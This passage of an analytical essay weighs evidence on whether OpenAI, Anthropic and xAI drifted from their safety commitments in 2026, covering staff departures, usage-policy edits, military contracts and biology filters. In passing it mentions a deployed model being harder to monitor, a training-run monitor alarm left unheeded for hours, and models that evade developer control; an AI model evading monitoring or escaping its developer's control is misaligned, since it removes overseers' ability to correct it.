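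There is a good case for putting safety inside development. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and hard to change, while people inside the project can influence its training. The disadvantage is that Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. If Jain wanted to delay a model, she might first have to persuade a manager who also wanted the research to advance, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about the disagreement. Gizmodo was sarcastic about the turnover of OpenAI's safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to launch products faster.

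The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded it. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The division may not have been entirely new, since OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the work.

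Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the subjects together. This could matter for dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as the cyber skill and autonomy at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. However, Jain can still look across all the subjects.

OpenAI's conduct over the following weeks counts against the harshest reading. About a week after the reported closure, it paused some of its work on Astra, and in September it gave the model its highest risk rating. Evidently someone at OpenAI could still stop work, at least after the embarrassing Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes that committee as having final approval over safety decisions.

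But Astra was already on sale by then. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI that month why it had deployed a model it knew was harder to monitor. Outsiders would learn more from a record of whether the committee considered a delay than from any organisation chart.

### The dismissals and resignation of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

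OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

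The researchers dispute this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni says OpenAI objected that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that it implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

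In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its models monitorable and giving outside auditors access.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can discover a real violation and punish it more harshly when the employee has been inconvenient. It would help to know how OpenAI treats a salesperson who mishandles information in the same way. Employers have good reasons not to discuss dismissals in public, especially if they fear a lawsuit. If OpenAI withheld the details from the dismissed employees themselves, legal caution might explain it, but privacy wouldn't.

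OpenAI had already fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security. Two disputes like this are more worrying than one, but most of the details in both come from people who lost their jobs. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. That fear is easier to test, because outsiders can see whether METR keeps its access.

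David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned the same week and gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. According to 新智元, he added that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also described how, after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in, a monitor raised the alarm during a training run but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

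The essay is better evidence than the resignation. An auditor could check the two and a half hours against OpenAI's logs, but Robinson's claim that the "culture is broken" is harder to test. Much of his complaint is that OpenAI still works by trial and error even though its models can now do far more damage. If he is right, OpenAI could have drifted without cutting any of its safety work.

### Exits at Anthropic and xAI

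Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his farewell letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment fifteen days later. Sharma may have known that the change was coming, but the letter was vague enough to fit almost any bad news about Anthropic, so nobody could have used it to predict the revision.

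Jacob Coxon was more explicit when he left Anthropic in September, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Because Coxon worked on training, his exit did not shrink the safety teams. He was also criticising a strategy that Anthropic openly defends, so his account is better evidence about the risks of that strategy than about a recent change in the company's priorities.

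Two people who stayed then publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried, and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals kept companies developing AI. These statements are alarming, but they are little evidence of drift, since a company can fear its technology and still keep its promises. They are also slight evidence in Anthropic's favour, because team leaders would be less likely to speak under their own names if the company punished dissent.

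Half of xAI's founding members had left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). The two most recent to leave posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk, who runs the company, suggested that their departures had been his decision. The farewells don't link the departures to safety, so they better illustrate how quickly people leave AI companies in general.

### How many would have left anyway?

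Outsiders would need to know the turnover among other staff to judge whether safety staff are leaving unusually fast. Leading developers don't publish it, and the available figures for OpenAI are rough. The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, only 5 were still there in October 2024, which is equivalent to about 30 percent leaving each year.

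The best-known figure for safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. At a turnover rate of 30 percent a year, six or seven of the 30 would leave in eight months. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 left, roughly twice as many.

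This suggests that something unusual happened in 2024, but the comparison is shaky. Some of the 29 authors worked on safety or policy themselves, and several left together to found Anthropic, so they aren't a good sample of ordinary staff. Kokotajlo's count is a critic's estimate. It also follows a single group of people, so it would be the same even if OpenAI had hired 20 new safety researchers in the meantime.

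Rapid growth also reduces the share of long-serving staff. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024. Even if nobody had left, more than half of its staff would have been there for less than a year. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees", but that could result mostly from hiring rather than departures.

An outsider who counts only departures can't tell whether a safety team is shrinking, because new safety staff rarely make the news unless they are famous. In August 2024, while the researchers on Kokotajlo's list were leaving, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Robinson was advertising for a safety transparency editor about three weeks before he resigned. A board member and a vacancy don't make up for the loss of 14 researchers, but a count of departures would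 leave out both.

### Who leaves and who talks?

Departures may rise when employees can sell their shares, even if the company's safety work hasn't changed. Researchers whose shares have made them rich can afford to resign over a disagreement they might once have tolerated, or to stop working altogether. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

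Rivals also recruit one another's staff. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI safety leader, had also gone there. Such moves may reflect a better offer, a disagreement or both. Other people leave over different complaints. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

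Outsiders also hear only from people who are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The Obsolete Newsletter dates the practice to 2019 or earlier. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and told the news site Vox about the terms.

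Altman then said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days the company removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June, current and former employees of leading developers demanded a "right to warn" the public in an open letter, reproduced by VentureBeat. Several laws now protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

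Because of the old agreements, leavers' silence before May 2024 is nearly worthless as evidence that they were satisfied. Some of the later rise in public criticism may also have come from people who had held the same views for years. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, because someone who didn't mean the criticism would be unlikely to have risked so much money for the freedom to make it. He could still have been wrong about OpenAI.

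Employees who stay seldom explain their reasons in public, and their silence doesn't necessarily mean approval. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs. Employees who are content with their company's safety work have even less reason to say so publicly.

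A departure that looks like a sign of declining commitment to safety can also cause that decline. The Obsolete Newsletter describes the dilemma of a safety researcher who thinks the company has the wrong priorities. Resigning publicly puts pressure on management, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. This matters little if management would never have listened, but if it might have, the company has lost the people most likely to persuade it.

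Brundage's exit had some of this effect. A colleague who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards and mentioned both his departure and the disbanding of the team. A company could lose most of its safety staff in this way without its managers deciding to care less about safety. Observers would then probably conclude that the first people to leave had been right.

### Staffing facts worth publishing

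Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few facts each year. Any of these facts might still have an innocent explanation, but they would be better evidence of whether a company is drifting than a list of resignations.

| Fact | Change that would suggest drift | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of staff who work on safety | A steady fall while models become more dangerous | Software now runs tests that people used to run |
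| Share of computing power used for safety | A steady fall, or a wider definition that hides one | Researchers found cheaper methods |
| Who can stop a release | The decision passes to someone responsible for sales or launch dates | The new decision-maker is more senior and stricter |
| Delays that safety staff requested, and the outcomes | Managers refuse a growing share | Staff now request delays over smaller problems |

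The shares of staff and computing power devoted to safety are the easiest measures to manipulate, particularly after a company puts safety and research under the same management, as OpenAI did. It can then count many of the same people as either. For the shares to be comparable over time, the company would have to publish its definition of safety work and keep to it. Altman's restatement of the 20 percent pledge shows how much a change of definition can matter.

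The number of vetoes alone is also hard to interpret. If nobody at Larkfield vetoed a release last year, its testers may have fixed every problem early, or they may have learned that objecting is pointless. The number of delays they requested helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose they got seven of the ten delays they requested two years ago, but only one of ten this year. Unless their requests had become much more trivial, that would be stronger evidence of drift than almost any resignation. If they requested only one delay this year and got it, their success rate would be perfect, but an outsider should want to know why they had requested so few.

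Few of these figures would help a rival build a better model, so a company with nothing to hide would risk little by publishing them.

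## What do terms of use and choices of customer show?

Developers keep most of their staffing figures private, but they have to publish their terms of use so that customers know the rules. These terms also affect a company's income, since banning a use turns away customers who might have paid for it.

### What usage terms do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids uses such as developing weapons, running scams and making high-stakes decisions about people's jobs or housing without human review. It also lets OpenAI grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions". It helps to allocate blame by reminding users that they still have their own legal and professional duties.

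Unlike the promises in a safety framework, most rules in the terms of use bind the customer rather than the developer. OpenAI says it monitors and enforces its rules, but it sets no standard for how many violations it must catch, and it can change or waive a rule whenever it likes. A company therefore seldom breaks a promise by deleting a ban, but the deletion can show which customers it now wants.

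An edit to terms of use often shows only what the company's lawyers are worried about. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its rules on legal and medical advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that little had changed except the wording and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract, although some lawyers had celebrated what they took to be a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Any competent firm would have made the same revision. The law firm Baker Donelson noted that Anthropic had made a similar one two months earlier, and that both fitted new state laws on AI in health care.

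### How many edits matter?

ConductAtlas, a company that sells alerts about changes to online terms, keeps an archive of OpenAI's documents. ConductAtlas's *Policy Update Mechanism* counted 11 changes in a 30-day period around May 2026, but its *Policy Drift Analysis* (2026) lists only six changes of medium or high severity in the seven months after monitoring began in March. If OpenAI had kept up the May pace for all seven months, fewer than one in ten recorded changes would have been rated medium or high.

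The record for the usage policies is even noisier. ConductAtlas started to monitor them on 11 May, and none of the first four edits it recorded altered a rule:

| Date in 2026 | Recorded edit |
| --- | --- |
| 23 May | ConductAtlas found different options in the language menu |
| 25 June | ConductAtlas found that the list of languages had gone |
| 29 June | ConductAtlas found a list of languages on the page again |
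| 26 July | ConductAtlas found identical text before and after |

ConductAtlas sells alerts, so it has a reason to record as many changes as it can, though it did label these edits as minor. Its ratings also measure the effect on consumers, who might not notice if a developer started selling to a military. OpenAI's own changelog supports the low count, since it shows no revision of the usage policies between October 2025 and October 2026.

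OpenAI's changelog has only 14 entries since February 2021, and some omit the most important changes. In the entry for 10 January 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", but did not mention that it had deleted its ban on military use that day.

### The end of the military bans

Before that edit, OpenAI's policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The edit removed the second phrase and kept the first as an example under a broader rule against harming people. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) publicized the deletion two days later.

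OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, The Decoder reported. It also had a specific customer in mind: DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old ban had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This is a reasonable justification, because most people would not call protecting software from hackers warfare.

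It doesn't explain the size of the change, because OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for cyber defence. Stephanie Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up a lucrative defence market. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the remaining language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. The institute also noted that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was a major defence contractor.

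In February 2025, Google dropped a stronger promise not to provide AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Because Google had imposed this limit on itself, dropping it is more relevant to drift than a new rule for customers.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to brief the Pentagon on where AI was heading. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta and Anthropic among the companies that banned military uses and then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

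As with the competitor clauses, so many companies made this change that it reveals little about any one of them. The simplest explanation is that they wanted the contracts, which followed Google's reversal by five months and OpenAI's by eighteen. But the companies may also have changed their minds. OpenAI now argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against authoritarian states, and many people with no financial interest agree. The two explanations are hard to separate because the new view was also profitable. A company's choice reveals more when its view and its income conflict, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

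### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Customers on those networks used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

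Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI. One was mass domestic surveillance, including surveillance that is currently legal. For example, Amodei said that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei considered today's AI too unreliable for these weapons, but didn't rule them out forever.

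The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop the restrictions, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", which he said had never happened to an American company. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to the restrictions on principle, saying in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the compromise wording the company had received would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, 2026).

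Anthropic let the 27 February deadline pass. In March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that overly constrained AI could shut down mid-operation. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

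The refusal is evidence of Anthropic's commitment because it carried risks, and Anthropic knew roughly what they were, since Amodei listed the threats before the deadline. He may have been bluffing, hoping the military depended too much on Claude to carry them out. The refusal may also have pleased staff and customers who dislike surveillance. But Anthropic kept its position after the Pentagon had acted, when a bluff would have been pointless, so the best explanation is that it cared about these two limits.

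Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that it cared as much about its other promises. Two days before Amodei's statement, the company had removed the pause commitment from its safety framework. The refusal also didn't give it much control over the uses it allowed. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

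### OpenAI's contract

On the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks that day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published parts of the contract, which lets the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

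The limits vary from one text to the next:

| Text | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's conditions, 26 February | None that are fully autonomous, for now | No mass surveillance, even if legal |
| OpenAI's red lines, 28 February | No use of its technology to direct them | No mass surveillance |
| Contract as first published | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information |
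| Amendment, 2 March | No change announced | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| OpenAI's principles, July | Allowed only with "appropriate" human judgment; targeting not ruled out | No unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring |

The first version of the contract mentioned only "private information", which left room for using data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained. Amodei had described the same gap in his statement. OpenAI closed the gap within days, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a widespread backlash. The amendment still covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes Americans whose records turn up in a search for someone else.

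OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It said it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. It also argued that technical controls enforce its limits better than contract language alone. Its models run only in the cloud, which OpenAI says prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons. The company also runs its own filters and involves engineers with security clearance.

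But the published text is weaker than OpenAI's summary. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. In the excerpts, only the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems has a date. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", some of which the Pentagon could rewrite. The full contract might settle this, but The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of national security partnerships told a critic she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

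In July OpenAI published principles for such work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they are consistent with the February red lines, but they are easier to satisfy. The principles do not require a human to decide on "every discrete system action", as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that picked its own targets within those limits might qualify, although it would get closer scrutiny. The February contract was already conditional, so the principles may be a fuller statement of the same position. If so, the short version OpenAI gave the public in February was misleadingly strict.

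There is also an unresolved dispute about what the Pentagon bought. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says no active contract contains the phrase. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. The clause may have had an ordinary purpose, since chatbots refuse many requests that are routine for an army. It shows that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI supplied one.

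OpenAI no longer had a ban on military work, so the contract did not break one. A commercial motive explains the timing well, since the Pentagon had just lost a supplier and Altman himself called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI may sincerely believe that the military should have good AI, but it gave up nothing by acting on that belief here.

### Customers Anthropic turned away

Amodei's February statement also says that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the real loss may have been smaller. If Anthropic was short of computer chips, for example, it could have sold the same capacity to someone else. The decision may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears that the company puts principle before revenue.

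Critics could also suggest other motives for refusing Chinese customers. Doing so might win favour in Washington, and it makes it harder for Chinese rivals to study Claude or train their models on its answers. Amodei was writing to persuade the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a supplier, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. If Anthropic was seeking favour, it had failed within weeks. Amodei presents the decision as defending America's lead in AI, and a company that shared this aim but cared little about dangerous models might have done the same. The decision is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's views on China than of the weight it gives to its safety promises.

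Restrictions on rivals are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's November policy forbids customers to train competing models on OpenAI's outputs, on the grounds that abilities can spread this way without the safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also protects OpenAI from cheap imitators. Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective for people using it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Because customers would get no notice, outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic applied the restriction only where it said it would.

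### Biology filters

Anthropic's biology filters relate more directly to the dangers in its safety framework. At launch, they blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5, because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Constantin reported that Amodei says biologists joke about how strict the filters are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

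Anthropic lost customers because of the filters, but the filters also let it start selling the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Blocking biology questions brought in less money than releasing the model unprotected would have, but probably more than a delay would have, since most customers don't ask about biology.

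In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filters and reduced the number of blocked requests by about 85 percent. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* called this a loosening, which is right for ordinary users. Whether protection against weapons became weaker depends on which requests now get through, and the 85 percent figure doesn't show that. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests, protection is unchanged, but if they include only 5, it has fallen by half.

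Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests. The filter also continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. Drug companies are among the customers most likely to pay for a model that is good at biology, so a company that narrowed the filter mainly for money would have had good reason to unblock their work first. Anthropic is now building separate access for verified researchers, and how strictly it verifies them will be better evidence of its priorities than the 85 percent.

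### Advertising in ChatGPT

A company's incentives can also change even if it doesn't loosen its rules. OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for advertising services, advertising tools and merchants' product listings. Two of the six significant changes that ConductAtlas counted expanded advertising. None of this breaks a promise in OpenAI's safety framework.

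Advertising changes what OpenAI earns from a conversation. A subscriber pays the same each month however much they use ChatGPT, and heavier use raises OpenAI's computing costs. A user who sees advertisements can bring in more money by staying longer or by asking about things to buy. OpenAI therefore has a new reason to make ChatGPT hard to stop using and to let advertisers influence its answers. Its usage policies forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people, but they don't limit how OpenAI designs its own product.

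Advertising in ChatGPT has a strong innocent explanation. It can fund free access for people who can't afford a subscription, and many respectable newspapers depend on it. Its arrival is therefore a reason to watch for drift, but not a sign of it. A better sign would be OpenAI rejecting a change that protected distressed users because the change shortened their conversations. Outsiders could also check whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, a cruder effect, by asking it the same questions about a product before and after its maker starts to advertise.

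### Who was waiting, and who checks?

To tell which edits to the terms of use matter, it helps to ask whether the new term allows a specific use that someone was waiting to buy, and whether the company enforces the ban that remains.

| Change | Was a buyer waiting? | Can outsiders check the remaining limits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's edits to the language menu | No | Not relevant |
| OpenAI's deletion of its military ban | Yes, at least for cyber defence | Only in part; it can grant private exceptions |
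| OpenAI's classified contract | Yes, the Pentagon | Hardly; the full contract is secret |
| Anthropic's narrower biology filters | Partly; drug developers still have to wait | Partly, by sending the model test questions |

Companies often learn that a rule is too broad when it blocks a harmless customer, so relaxing a rule while a buyer is waiting doesn't by itself show drift. The change is more suspicious when the company removes much more of the rule than that customer needed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

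Enforcing a ban is harder to fake than publishing one, because a company that still means it will sometimes lose a sale, close a paying customer's account or block a request that the customer badly wants answered. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it can independently verify that the military respects its limits, but it accepts in its July principles that its view "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract paperwork that The Intercept obtained.

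## Can a company's whole record show what drives it?

A company can usually give an innocent explanation for any single edit, launch or resignation. If it needs one every few weeks, outsiders have reason to be more sceptical, so a long record might show what drives a company even when no single decision does. In October 2026, two people reviewed the same year of Anthropic's record and reached opposite conclusions.

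*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to criticism of a leaked draft bill on AI safety. Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. The table shortens both lists from Mowshowitz's summary. Items in the same row do not answer each other.

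| Calvin's reasons for doubt | Amodei's costly decisions |
| --- | --- |
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Support for California's SB 53 |
| $500 billion in deals for computing power | Strict biology filters |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The Mythos delay |
| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | An essay on policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
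| The end of the pause commitment | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms |
| A separate, weaker compliance framework | Support for limits on chip exports |
| A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude | No sales to companies based in China |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Long risk reports and system cards |
| The draft federal bill | A gift of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund |

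Amodei also answered Calvin's items. He described the first four as ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his September call for slower AI development. He defended the pause decision and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

### What did the decisions cost?

Anthropic gave up much more for some of Amodei's nine decisions than for others. By Anthropic's account, its dispute with the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars, and the biology filters and the Mythos delay probably both reduced its sales. Supporting limits on chip exports cost it much less, because Anthropic doesn't sell chips and the limits hold back its Chinese rivals. An essay takes some time and perhaps loses the company some goodwill in Washington.

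The largest sum may be the gift to the public benefit fund. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the gift is 5 percent of the company, it was worth about $75 billion at that price. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money, but the gift doesn't make it any more likely to delay a dangerous model. A sacrifice shows how much a company values safety only if the company could have avoided the sacrifice by accepting more danger.

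Political damage to a company is harder to measure. Amodei says that Anthropic backed SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger law than California passed. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its views on safety could make it a political target. The warning slightly supports Amodei's account, but companies selling shares list almost every risk because they fear lawsuits. Complying with SB 53 was also easier for Anthropic than for a rival without a safety framework, since Anthropic had already written one.

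### Who else would have made them?

Calvin's first four items reveal little about motive. Almost any company at the frontier would want its own chips, more computing power and AI that speeds up its research, including one that sincerely believed in what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He argues that this works far better from the frontier, and staying there takes enormous computing power. Someone who considers the strategy reckless can reasonably criticize Anthropic for all four items, but they are weak evidence that its priorities have changed, because Amodei says it has followed this strategy for years.

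Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown is harder to interpret. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leading company motivated only by profit might welcome a slowdown that kept every company in its current place. However, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and companies that are behind would normally oppose such a freeze. Anthropic's later spending will be better evidence than the essay. If the company keeps expanding its automated AI research as fast as before, Amodei can no longer defend the spending by saying it came before the essay.

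Imagining that a rival had made the same decision also helps. Google has designed its own AI chips for years, and few people would take that as a sign that it cares less about safety. Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding rules on models used only inside the company, and that Anthropic was the first to create such a document. OpenAI now has a separate compliance document too, so any objection to the practice applies to both companies. The comparison also weakens Amodei's point about long system cards, because OpenAI publishes them as well. But if xAI had refused the Pentagon's terms and faced the same consequences, hardly anyone would have dismissed the refusal as ordinary business.

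It can be fair to judge two companies differently for the same act. Anthropic has promised more than most companies, so the same act can be drift at Anthropic and consistent behaviour at xAI. But if the act endangers the public, it does so whichever company is responsible.

### The draft bill and the letter to Congress

The draft bill that started the argument was confidential until Politico obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department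 and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. He thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today, and that Anthropic was putting its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. He wanted the government to be able to block the model before any argument in court, because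 some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also worried that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator the company had chosen.

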